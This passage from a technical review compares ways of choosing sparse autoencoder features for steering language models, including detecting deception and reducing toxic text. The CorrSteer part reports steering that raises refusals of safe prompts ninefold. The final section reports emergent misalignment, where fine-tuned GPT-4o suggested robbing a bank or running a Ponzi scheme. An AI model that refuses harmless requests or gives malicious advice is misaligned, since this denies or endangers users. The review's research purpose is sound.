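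The team then steered with the sampled features on 50 neutral openings and counted how many listed tokens appeared in the text. The average rose from about 0.5–0.6 per text for all features to 1.1–1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing random features made no difference. The test is somewhat circular because the same list of tokens defines both the output score and success. Some of the improvement came from avoiding early layers, since features from later layers already averaged about 0.8 without a filter.

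### How much of the improvement comes from choosing

AxBench is a more independent test, because its judge checks for the labelled concept rather than for tokens from the logit lens. Arad and colleagues dropped the benchmark's concept-feature pairs with low output scores and tested the rest. The table lists their results on Gemma-2-9B above those Wu and colleagues reported for other methods. ReFT-r1, a method from the AxBench team, learns one direction per concept from labelled examples.

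| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, no filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, no filter (AxBench) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| ReFT-r1 (AxBench) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (AxBench) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting (AxBench) | 1.075 | 1.072 |

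With the strictest filter, SAE features scored about three times as high as in AxBench, but much of that gain had already appeared in a rerun without any filter. The unfiltered rerun accounts for 29% of the gain at layer 20 and 75% at layer 31. Compared with that rerun, the filter raised scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun scored higher because they drew different instructions or because LLM judges are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and combined the grades in a different order. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's grades and then averages those scores. Arad and colleagues averaged each grade over the five answers first and then took the harmonic mean, which never gives a lower score and often gives a higher one. Suppose one answer mentions the concept but ignores the request, with grades of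 2, 0 and 1 for concept, instruction and fluency, and another does the opposite, with 0, 2 and 1. AxBench's method scores both answers 0, so the overall score is 0. Arad and colleagues' method first averages the grades to 1, 1 and 1, so the overall score is 1.

This also makes the comparison with the other methods uncertain. At layer 31, the filtered features scored higher than ReFT-r1 (0.470 versus 0.401), but ReFT-r1's score comes from AxBench's original run. The rerun's procedure nearly tripled the score of unfiltered SAE features at that layer, and might have raised ReFT-r1's score too.

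Another limitation is that when the filter removes a feature, it drops the concept instead of finding a better feature for it. In the sample from all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. The filtered average therefore covers only concepts that already had a promising feature, while the average for prompting covers all concepts.

*From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for this by measuring the steering score at every level of coverage, from a few concept–feature pairs to all 500. The experiment used layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and compared two filters, the output score and an LLM judge that read explanations of what activates each feature and what intervening on it does. The area under the curve of steering score against coverage was 30.5% larger with the judge than with the output score, and 23.2% larger than with no filter. These figures imply that the output score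 did about 6% worse than no filter. Both filters reused the same steered answers and grades, so a change in grading cannot explain the difference. The output score may still have helped at some levels of coverage, since the area averages over all of them.

### Choosing by change in confidence

If input scores are a poor guide to steering, features that are easy to interpret might steer no better than others. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs across three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity.

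To measure interpretability, an LLM judge described each feature from 15 short texts and then predicted which of 14 new texts would activate it. The researchers averaged its accuracy over 100 features per SAE, and used the AxBench score to measure steering. They then compared the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of SAEs:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

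The correlation was 0.298, meaning that the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for SAEs with about 50 active features per token, and disappeared or reversed for those with more than 500. These figures compare whole SAEs, so they do not show whether the more interpretable features within one SAE steer better.

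The team also proposed a way to select features without a list of tokens. It uses the model's confidence in its top $k$ predictions:

$$C_k(p) = -\frac1k\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}\log p_j, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k(p_{\text{steered}})-C_k(p_{\text{unsteered}}).$$

A lower $C_k$ means a more confident model, despite the name "token confidence". The team set $k=1$, so only the most likely next token counts. If turning a feature up raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.8, $C_1$ falls from 1.61 to 0.22 and $\Delta C_1$ is −1.39. A large change in either direction makes the feature a candidate. The prompt was again neutral: "From my experience,".

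| AxBench score | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The study reports that token confidence improves on the output score by 52.52%, but the scores in the table show gains of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average. The larger figure seems to be a difference in percentage points. Compared with no selection, token confidence raised scores by about 128% on average and the output score raised them by about 75%, a difference of nearly 53 points.

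Some of the advantage may also be luck. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested several groups of features with large changes in confidence and kept the group that steered best for each SAE. Some groups had only one to five features from each end of the ranking, and the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. The groups chosen by output score were the same size, however. This comparison also uses a single judge and scoring rule, unlike the one between Arad and colleagues and AxBench, so it is better evidence that selection itself helps.

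The researchers also correlated each SAE's interpretability with its percentage gain in steering score from feature selection and found −0.069, which is indistinguishable from zero. More interpretable SAEs therefore did not gain more from selection. This is a narrower result than the study's claim that the correlation between interpretability and steering vanishes among the best features, because more interpretable SAEs could still have remained better for steering after selection. If two SAEs scored 0.1 and 0.2 and selection doubled both, their percentage gains would be equal and the second would still score higher.

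### Labels from tagged forum posts

Jørgensen and Hansen went back to choosing features by what they detect, but took more care over the labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". A feature flags a post if it is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. To match features with tags, they compared the flagged posts with the tagged ones using a calibrated F1 score:

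$$\text{F1}^c = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP}+w\,\text{FP}+\text{FN}}, \qquad w = \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

TP is the number of tagged posts the feature flags, FP the number of untagged posts it flags, and FN the number of tagged posts it misses. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is a constant. Ordinary F1 has $w=1$, which makes scores hard to compare between common and rare tags. The weight $w$ corrects for this and also sets how heavily false alarms count. Jørgensen and Hansen chose $\pi_0=0.001$, so for a tag on 1% of posts, each false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss.

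The researchers tried thresholds from 5% to 95% of tokens and kept the best one for each pair. The heavy penalty favours high thresholds, so a feature flags a post only if the topic takes up much of it. This matters because people leave out tags for side topics, so a post about PhD applications may mention Europe without having a tag for it. The researchers then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs per forum.

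On several forums, the chosen features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA, but not as well as prompting. On the concept grade alone, they came close to prompting. Part of the improvement probably came from easier concepts, because prompting also scored higher with the new labels. For example, baseball is easier to write about than "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts", an LLM-written label from the study by Wang, Hu and colleagues.

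But the features themselves were also better, since they steered better than randomly chosen ones even when both had the original LLM-written labels. This held without the output-score filter, which made only a modest difference when added. The result surprised Jørgensen and Hansen because the filter is the only part of their method that tests a feature's effect.

Their success is hard to reconcile with AxBench's failure to improve steering by picking better detectors. One possible explanation is that AxBench used a feature's highest activity anywhere in a text, so a feature that responds to a single word could score well. Jørgensen and Hansen measured how much of a post the feature was active on, which favours features that stay active throughout a discussion of baseball. Because a model learns to predict the next token, a feature that marks the current topic helps it predict more words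 on that topic. There is no similar reason for a feature that marks the word "primary" to promote that word again. No one has tested this explanation directly, and the two experiments also differed in their concepts, SAEs and choice of steering strengths.

Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the LLM judge made mistakes. When they turned up an ornithology feature, the model's biography of Walt Disney described him as a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, yet the judge gave it 0 for concept. When they turned up a feature related to medals, the model explained how to calculate a tip by multiplying silver medals by bronze ones, and the judge again gave it 0 for concept. Such errors can lower any method's score, but they probably lower steering's more, because steering tends to bring in a concept more strangely than a prompt does.

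The researchers could not use the method to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with that model's public SAEs. Even where steering worked, they described it as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for checking what a feature means than for running a product.

### AI agents that search for features

The methods so far apply a fixed rule to every feature, whereas a person would guess, test the guess on a few examples, and revise it. In *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can search this way. They gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, job postings and cats, and asked each agent to find the best feature for each concept in a dictionary of 131,072 features. The dictionaries came from layers 9 and 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

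An agent could write its own texts and see which features were active on them. After it had submitted a feature, the researchers compared that feature with a reference chosen by experts. The activation score measures how well a feature distinguishes texts that express the concept from other texts, including misleading ones such as English texts about Portuguese. The steering score depends on how relevant the steered answers are to the concept, on a scale from 0 to 4:

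$$\text{Steering} = 100\times\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{T_{\text{feature}}-\max(T_{\text{none}},\,T_{\text{random}})}{4}\right).$$

Here $T_{\text{feature}}$ is the average relevance when steering with the feature, $T_{\text{none}}$ without steering, and $T_{\text{random}}$ when steering in a random direction of the same size.

Kimi K3, the best agent at detection, had an activation score of 92.91, close to the experts' 98.92. Grok 4.6, the best at steering, scored 31.47, well below the experts' 57.75. These steering scores correspond to increases in relevance of about 1.3 points for Grok 4.6 and 2.3 for the experts.

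Tan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the agents' difficulty in finding features with a causal effect. But the agents could only see features' activity and could not try steering during the search, so it is unsurprising that they did better at finding detectors. The experts had a further advantage because some of their features came from ready-made steering presets on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. The result still shows that good evidence about activity is not enough to find features with a causal effect, even for an agent that can design its own tests.

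Some of those tests were careful. When searching for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found one that was active on sentences about cats, then tested it on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". The feature was active on those too, so the agent rejected it and chose the experts' feature instead. On Portuguese, the same agent misread its own results. It chose a feature that was more active on the English translation of a sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese version (3.81). Steering with that feature had no effect.

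GPT-5.6 Sol picked a Portuguese feature that was far less active than the experts' choice. On a third measure, which compares the two features' prominence in the whole dictionary, it scored 4 out of 200, where 100 means equal to the experts' choice. Yet it scored 88.8 for steering, compared with 85.0 for the experts' feature. An agent that ranked candidates by activity would have missed this feature.

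Both of these features are in layer 9 of a 42-layer model, a part of the network where Arad and colleagues found output scores near zero. Jørgensen and Hansen also had some success at layer 17, where a dinosaur feature made the model suggest dinosaur-themed names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school. Features in the first half of a network can therefore drive the output, so depth alone is not a good reason to exclude them.

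Unlike AxBench's score, the steering score in SAEScientist-Bench does not account for whether the answer still makes sense. For the concept of property listings, Kimi K3 chose a broader feature than two of the other agents. The broader feature steered more strongly, but 52.5% of the answers degenerated, compared with 32.5% for the narrower one.

### Behaviours with no characteristic word

Someone correcting misbehaviour usually cares about what the model does, not which topic it mentions. The output score is poorly suited to this because it depends on a fixed list of tokens. A deceptive model might answer "Sydney" instead of "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, or "yes" instead of "no" when asked whether a program passed its tests. The words depend on the question, so no list of 20 tokens can represent deception.

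A neutral prompt makes the problem worse. A prompt such as "In my experience," gives the model no question to answer dishonestly, so a feature that causes deception may barely affect the next token and get a score near zero. A feature whose listed tokens are "lie", "deceive" and "false" could get a high score, but turning it up might only make the model write about lying. AxBench would not reveal that the wrong feature had been chosen, because an honest essay about deception should get full marks for mentioning the concept.

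Token confidence does not need a word list, but it still relies on the next token after a neutral prompt. This is less of a problem for a behaviour like writing in Portuguese, which has no single characteristic word but changes the output on almost any prompt. A large change in token confidence shows that a feature affects the model's predictions but not what the feature does, so researchers still have to rely on its label.

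These objections follow from how the scores work, but experiments on deception would be needed to show how often they matter. Reasoning is partly comparable to deception because neither has a characteristic word. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% when steering with each of the three top-ranked features. Even an improvement would not have shown that a feature represents reasoning, because earlier researchers had raised scores on such tests with simple changes of wording.

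Both scores also measure only the effect of turning a feature up, but correcting a behaviour often means turning one down. A high score, like any positive steering result, does not show that the feature normally contributes to the behaviour.

A more suitable score would use prompts on which the model actually misbehaves. For each prompt $x$, one could take a bad answer $y_{\text{bad}}$ and a good one $y_{\text{good}}$, and measure how changing the feature affects

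$$\log p(y_{\text{bad}}\mid x)-\log p(y_{\text{good}}\mid x).$$

This works whatever words the answers contain, and it can be used to turn a feature down as well as up. But unlike the output score and token confidence, it requires examples of the misbehaviour.

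## Reducing toxic text: how many features to correct

Toxic language is easier to study than deception because classifiers can score any text for insults and profanity, and researchers have collected prompts that reliably provoke both. Deciding how many features to correct is harder. Many features are more active in toxic text than in polite text, and one could correct all of them, only the best, or some number in between.

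Correcting too many features could take more computation, damage unrelated abilities, or weaken the correction because some of the features push the model the wrong way.

Computation matters least once the model is running. The changes to a fixed set $S$ of features in one layer add up to a single vector,

$$v=\sum_{i\in S}c_i d_i ,$$

which researchers calculate once, so steering with 1,000 features takes no more work per token than steering with one. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, steered up to 31 layers at once and report less than 0.1% extra computation. Most of the computation goes into choosing the set. Testing 100 features separately takes 100 trials, but there are about $10^{29}$ ways to choose 50 of them.

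A weaker correction is possible because rankings by activity do not measure effects. Let $g_i$ be the improvement in behaviour per unit of direction $d_i$. For small changes, the total improvement is roughly

$$\Delta\approx\sum_{i\in S}c_i g_i .$$

If three features contribute 5, 3 and −2 points, correcting all three yields a gain of 6 points, while correcting only the first two yields 8. These sums leave out interactions between features, which become more numerous as more features are corrected.

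### Detoxifying with a single feature

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, found that steering one feature can be enough to reduce toxic text. They gave GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B a list of profane and derogatory terms and noted which features were active on the most tokens. They discarded features whose labels were unrelated to toxicity, which left three to eight per layer. They steered with each one separately, subtracting between 0.5 and 2.5 times its maximum activity at every token. The steered models continued 1,199 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of prompts that tend to lead to toxic text, and a classifier scored the results.

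On Gemma, steering the best feature reduced the average toxicity score to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than any of the five other methods the team tried, including fine-tuning and prompting. Fluency stayed about the same, and the largest drop on seven benchmarks of general ability was about 2%. On GPT-2, toxicity fell almost to zero, but at steering strengths of 1.5 and above nearly every continuation was incoherent. The team reported whichever feature reduced toxicity most, so someone who had to pick one in advance might do worse.

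The size of the dictionary also mattered. When the team used an SAE for Gemma with about 65,000 features instead of 16,000, toxicity after steering was 0.062 higher on average. They attributed this to feature splitting, and tried subtracting all the toxic features in a layer together:

$$h'=h-\bar\alpha\sum_{f\in F}d_f ,$$

where $F$ is the set of toxic features and $\bar\alpha$ is the average of their individual strengths. This reduced the gap to 0.01. The larger dictionary had probably spread toxicity over several features, but the sum is also a harder push. The sum of four perpendicular directions of equal length is twice as long as each of them, and longer still if they point in similar directions. Some of the recovery may therefore have come from greater strength.

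### Why one concept can take several features

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies feature splitting using an easily checked concept, the first letter of a word. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B had a feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L", so removing the whole concept would require both features.

They also found a less visible problem, which they named feature absorption. One feature was active on most tokens that start with "s", but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. It was about a fifth as closely aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main feature was, but about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the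 first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions $p$ and $q$, each of length 1, and the word "short" produces the activation $p+q$. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction pays a penalty of $1+1=2$ (times $\lambda$). An SAE whose "short" feature has the direction $p+q$ can turn the general feature off for this word and pay only

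$$\|p+q\|=\sqrt2\approx1.41 .$$

Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the second. Chanin and colleagues produced the same pattern in a toy SAE with four features when they made one feature occur only together with another. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with more in wider and sparser ones.

If toxicity works the same way, a general feature for insults might be inactive on "idiot" because a feature for that word has absorbed it. Ablating the general feature would then have no effect on "idiot". Absorption should affect steering less, since subtracting the general direction also cancels the part of it in the "idiot" feature. In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, ablation reduced toxicity less than strong steering, although strong steering would probably have had a larger effect even without absorption.

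### Taking the top features from a ranking

If one feature may miss part of a concept, the obvious remedy is to rank all the features and correct the top $k$. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, by Liu, Wang and Zou, tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, using SAEs with about 65,000 and 131,000 features. The three tasks were avoiding toxic text, writing with positive sentiment, and answering from a supplied passage when it contradicts what the model learned in training. For the toxicity task, they compared features' activity in pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, and measured success as the share of non-toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts.

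They compared four ways of ranking features: by difference in average activity (Diffmean), by difference in frequency (SAIF), by both (STA), and by mutual information (SpARE), which measures how much a feature's activity reveals about the kind of text.

The rankings can disagree sharply. Suppose half the texts are toxic and two features are active only in those. Feature A is rarely active but strong, and feature B is often active but weak:

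| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of toxic texts in which it is active | 10% | 80% |
| Activity when active | 10 | 1 |
| Difference in average activity | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Difference in frequency | 10 points | 80 points |
| Mutual information (counting only whether it is active) | 0.05 bits | 0.61 bits |

Diffmean would choose A, while SAIF and SpARE would choose B.

The steering vector adds the selected features that are more active in the wanted text ($F^+$) and subtracts those that are more active in the unwanted text ($F^-$), each multiplied by its average activity $\bar a_i$ in that kind of text:

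$$v=\sum_{i\in F^+}\bar a_i d_i-\sum_{i\in F^-}\bar a_i d_i .$$

The researchers increased $k$, the number of features corrected, from 100 to 1,500 in steps of 100. Success usually rose quickly, then levelled off or fell, and no ranking kept improving across the whole range. Diffmean's success rate at detoxifying Llama-2-7B became unusually high only because the model had collapsed into meaningless text. A toxicity classifier does not flag such text, so counting only toxic answers would have led to choosing the worst setting.

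In a separate test on Gemma, selecting ten times as many features lowered the detoxification rate by 1.4 to 3.3 points, depending on the ranking. This fits the idea that lower-ranked features push the wrong way. But each added feature usually makes $v$ longer, so the steering may just have been too strong. Testing the added features one at a time would have helped separate these explanations.

The team also tested whether the ranking had found the best set of a given size. With $k=100$, they kept the top 50 features and drew the other 50 at random from those ranked 51st to 150th. They repeated this 32 times, and some of the partly random sets did better than the top 100. This shows that the ranking is unreliable for the lower half of the set, but it doesn't show that the better sets are much better. If the features ranked 51st to 150th were equally useful, about half the random sets would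 beat the top 100 by chance. The sets that did better would need a second test on new prompts to confirm the difference.

### Adding a feature's neighbours

Liu and colleagues suspected that the rankings were separating features that had split from the same concept. Their method, neighbour integrated feature selection (NIFS), looks for these features by the similarity of their directions:

1. Take the top $2k$ features in the ranking as a pool.
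2. Starting from the top of the ranking, add a feature to the core set.
3. Find the $\beta$ features in the pool whose directions are most similar to it, and add them to the neighbour set.
4. Continue down the ranking until the two sets together contain $k$ features.
5. Multiply each neighbour's strength by its highest cosine similarity to any core feature.

With $k=100$ and $\beta=3$, for example, the set would have about 25 core features and 75 neighbours if none overlapped. A neighbour with an average activity of 4 and a similarity of 0.25 would get a strength of 1. NIFS therefore uses the same number of features as the original method, but gives many of them a lower strength.

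The table shows the percentage of non-toxic continuations. Without steering, both models scored about 63%.

| Ranking | Llama-2-7B: top $k$ | Llama-2-7B: NIFS | Gemma-2-2B: top $k$ | Gemma-2-2B: NIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffmean | 80.80 | 85.30 | 73.77 | 73.79 |
| SAIF | 73.10 | 74.63 | 72.86 | 73.32 |
| STA | 72.27 | 74.48 | 73.66 | 74.36 |
| SpARE | 76.55 | 77.83 | 71.27 | 75.48 |

NIFS improved all 24 averages across the three tasks, by 0.02 to 4.50 points, with a median of about 1.2. Seventeen of the gains were significant at a lenient threshold ($p<0.1$) over five runs. Fluency barely changed. On the larger Gemma-3-12B, 11 of 12 scores improved, but the gains in detoxification were all below one point. The researchers also tuned $\beta$, a parameter the original rankings lack, for each task, so some of the smaller gains may come from tuning.

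Replacing the neighbours with random features from the pool gave better evidence that they matter, as the detoxification rate was 2 to 6 points lower than with NIFS. Using only the core features, a smaller set, was also worse than using the original top $k$.

The neighbours are less clearly fragments of the same concept. For Diffmean's fifth-ranked feature on Gemma, whose label mentions vulgar sexual expressions, the neighbours included a feature for profanity, with a similarity of 0.24. But the most similar pairs among the published examples had labels with no obvious connection. A feature for differing perspectives in relationships had a similarity of 0.54 with one for women's health in the workplace and 0.44 with one for programming errors. These similarities are far too high for random directions, so they are not due to chance, but features with similar directions need not have labels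 with related meanings.

### One feature per layer

Cho and colleagues limited the number of features in a different way, by taking at most one from each layer. They tested the method on questions with known answers and on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. For each feature, they calculated the correlation between its activity $a_i$ and the success $y$ of the answer:

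$$r_i=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a_i,y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(a_i)\operatorname{Var}(y)}} .$$

They measured activity only while the model was generating its answer, because features active in the prompt may just reflect the question. They set the steering strength to the feature's average activity in successful answers.

CorrSteer-S uses the one feature with the highest correlation in any layer. CorrSteer-A uses the top feature from every layer after the first, which gives 25 features in Gemma-2-2B. CorrSteer-P starts with the same features but keeps only those that improve accuracy on a validation set when used alone. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, in percent:

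| Test | No steering | CorrSteer-S | CorrSteer-P | CorrSteer-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.7 | 55.5 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 59.5 | 62.4 | 66.0 | 62.1 |
| HarmBench (refusals) | 46.6 | 46.6 | 66.1 | 73.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.4 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 40.3 |

Steering a single feature had no effect on refusals, but steering one per layer raised them by 27 points. Removing features that failed the intervention test helped on ambiguous BBQ questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of 31 features passed that test for HarmBench, but only 5 of 31 did for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Correlation with success therefore predicted a feature's effect well on some tasks and poorly on others.

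Pruning (CorrSteer-P) did worse than CorrSteer-A on HarmBench, perhaps because the validation set was small. It contained about 12 prompts (3% of about 400), so a single prompt changed the measured accuracy by about eight points. The final refusal rate for CorrSteer-P also had a standard deviation of 20 points across five runs.

To measure damage, the team used a side effect ratio:

$$\text{SER}=\frac{\text{answers that became wrong}}{\text{all answers that changed between right and wrong}} .$$

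On MMLU, CorrSteer-A corrected 697 wrong answers and made 182 correct ones wrong, so the ratio of harmful changes to all changes was 0.21. Fine-tuning reached about the same accuracy but corrected 1,616 answers and made 1,108 wrong, for a ratio of 0.41. The ratio helps show how many answers a method disturbs to achieve its gain, but it covers only the task the researchers were trying to improve, so it misses most off-target effects.

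One such effect appeared when Cho and colleagues varied the steering strength on Gemma. Steering at the normal strength raised the model's refusals of harmful requests from 46% to 60%, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts from 2% to 22% (from 4 to 37 of 169 prompts). The researchers call this over-refusal low, which is hard to accept at nine times the original rate. The safe prompts come from the XSTest benchmark. Its score hardly moved in the main results because it combines safe and unsafe prompts, so extra refusals of unsafe prompts can offset extra refusals of safe ones.

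Adding one random feature per layer did much more damage, reducing MMLU accuracy to 6%, mostly because the model stopped answering in the required format. Part of CorrSteer's gain on MMLU also comes from formatting. In one run, forcing the unsteered model to choose A, B, C or D raised accuracy from 52.2% to 55.4%, compared with 56.3% for CorrSteer-A. Even so, after the researchers removed 11 formatting-related features, steering with the other 14 kept 89% of the average gain on MMLU and gave better results on ambiguous BBQ questions than steering with all 25.

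The method worked much less well when the team used it to turn features down. When they subtracted the features most associated with failure in each layer, accuracy on unambiguous BBQ questions fell from 75% to 12%. This may be because some features that are active in wrong answers are also necessary for right ones.

### Choosing the effect instead of the features

The methods so far choose features and add their directions, but this does not always make the model produce more of what a feature detects. For example, the "primary" feature made Gemma 2 repeat "school". Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) found a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B, which is active on months in dates such as "1st of January" but makes the model write the digits of years (*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*).

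Their method, SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS), therefore starts from the effect. The researchers steer the model with a vector $x$, let it write short texts, and run those texts through the unsteered model and the SAE. The effect $y$ is the change in every feature's average activity:

$$y=\mathbb E_{\text{steered}}[a]-\mathbb E_{\text{unsteered}}[a].$$

They measured this for 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear model, $\hat y=xM+b$, which predicts the effects of any other vector. To increase feature $j$, they take column $M_j$, which is the direction that should increase it most, and subtract a term for the effects that steering tends to have whatever the vector:

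$$s=\frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|}-\frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|}.$$

The formula does not explicitly penalise side effects, but the training data partly account for them. Chalnev and colleagues scaled every training vector until it worsened the model's predictions by a fixed amount. A vector that disturbed many features reached that limit at a lower strength, so its measured effect on any one feature was smaller. They also solved directly for a vector that would change the target feature and leave all the others alone, but this scored only 0.12 on average, compared with 0.36 for SAE-TS.

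Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, extended the method to several target features. Their version, FGAA, compares feature activity in wanted and unwanted examples. It discards features that are active on more than 1% of tokens or that mainly mark the start of a text, then keeps those with the largest differences. These form a target vector $t$, which replaces the single feature:

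$$s=\frac{Mt}{\|Mt\|}-\frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|}.$$

The team tested the methods on nine topics and tones, including weddings, anger and praise. They multiplied a score for the wanted behaviour by a score for coherence, each between 0 and 1. The comparison included contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the difference between the average activations of wanted and unwanted texts, without using an SAE.

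| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| One feature's decoder direction | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| CAA | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| SAE-TS, one target feature | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| FGAA, one to eight target features | 0.470 | 0.398 |

On the smaller model, about two-thirds of the improvement from the first row to the last came from targeting the effect of the same single feature. Targeting several features accounts for at most the remaining third, because Soo and colleagues also tuned the number of features for each task. The FGAA and SAE-TS vectors were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89. For anger on Gemma-2-9B, tuning selected one feature and the two vectors were identical, yet they scored 0.212 and 0.236, so differences of that size between methods may be noise.

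FGAA can also target features for reduction, but this often made the results worse. Soo and colleagues suggest that the wanted examples share features, while the unwanted ones can differ from them in many ways. In their praise task, the features to increase were mostly about encouragement and approval, while those to reduce included crime, humour and fatigue. The reverse may be true of detoxification, because toxic text has recognisable features and polite text can be about anything. This could explain why subtracting features worked for Goyal and colleagues. Neither SAE-TS nor FGAA was tested on toxicity in these studies.

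The effect measurements also cast doubt on finding related features by their similar directions, as NIFS does. Chalnev and colleagues started from a wedding feature in an early Gemma model and searched for related features by direction and by effect. They found the bride and groom, ceremony and venue features only when they searched by effect. This is a single example, and they judged by eye which features belonged, so the evidence is only suggestive.

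### All, one or a chosen few

CAA comes close to correcting every feature at once, because the difference between two average activations contains all the features' differences:

$$\bar h^+-\bar h^-=\sum_i(\bar a_i^+-\bar a_i^-)d_i+\text{what the SAE missed}.$$

In the detoxification tests by Liu and colleagues, CAA scored 67.9% on Llama-2-7B, while the four top-$k$ methods scored between 72.3% and 80.8%. The difference was smaller on Gemma-2-2B, where CAA scored 70.8% and the top-$k$ methods scored between 71.3% and 73.8%. But in tests where Gemma's memory conflicted with a supplied passage, CAA did slightly better than all four rankings, with or without neighbours. Correcting everything was therefore worse for toxicity, but not for every task.

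In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed features from such a vector on Llama-3.1-8B, keeping between 1,000 and 10,000 of 131,072. The best setting beat the full vector for five of six behaviours, including flattery, but not for refusal. Success generally fell as they gradually added the discarded features back. But there were only 50 prompts per behaviour, so each of the five improvements amounts to between two and five prompts. The best number of features also varied across the whole range from 1,000 to 10,000.

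Whether one feature is enough depends partly on how strongly it is steered. Goyal and colleagues subtracted up to 2.5 times a feature's maximum activity, while CorrSteer-S added only a feature's average activity in successful answers. Steering one feature strongly can sometimes replace steering several weakly, but it risks making the text incoherent, as happened with GPT-2. A fair comparison between one feature and many would use steering vectors of the same total length or match the methods on fluency.

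For toxicity, the evidence favours a selected set of features over both extremes, but it does not give a number that would apply to another model. The useful sets ranged from a handful of features to hundreds, with different dictionaries and strengths. CorrSteer-P comes closest to choosing features by their effect on behaviour, but it tests them separately, so it can keep two that have the same effect and reject one that helps only in combination. An alternative is to add one feature at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the current set. Choosing 10 out of 100 features this way would take 955 trials, compared with about 17 trillion for testing every possible set of 10. Each trial would also have to check fluency and answers to harmless requests, because a model that has collapsed or refuses everything would get an excellent toxicity score.

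## Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o: features chosen by change in activity

The rankings used for toxicity compare how active a feature is in two kinds of text. When further training has given a model a bad behaviour, researchers can instead run the original model and the further-trained model on the same text. Features that are much more active in the further-trained model are candidates for the cause.

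Wang and colleagues used this comparison to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow field begins to misbehave in many others. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small dataset.) Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it started giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a short account of the work by Wang's team, compares two answers to a user who asked for ten quick ways to make money. The original GPT-4o suggested freelancing and selling valuables. The model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

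Wrong advice about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, mathematics and science had the same effect, while correct advice in the same fields did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. To measure misalignment, the team asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An LLM judge rated the malice of each answer from 1 to 5, and the misalignment score is the percentage of answers rated 4 or 5.

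### From two million features to ten

The first step is to calculate how much each feature's average activity changed:

$$\Delta_i=\bar a_i^{\,\text{after}}-\bar a_i^{\,\text{before}} .$$

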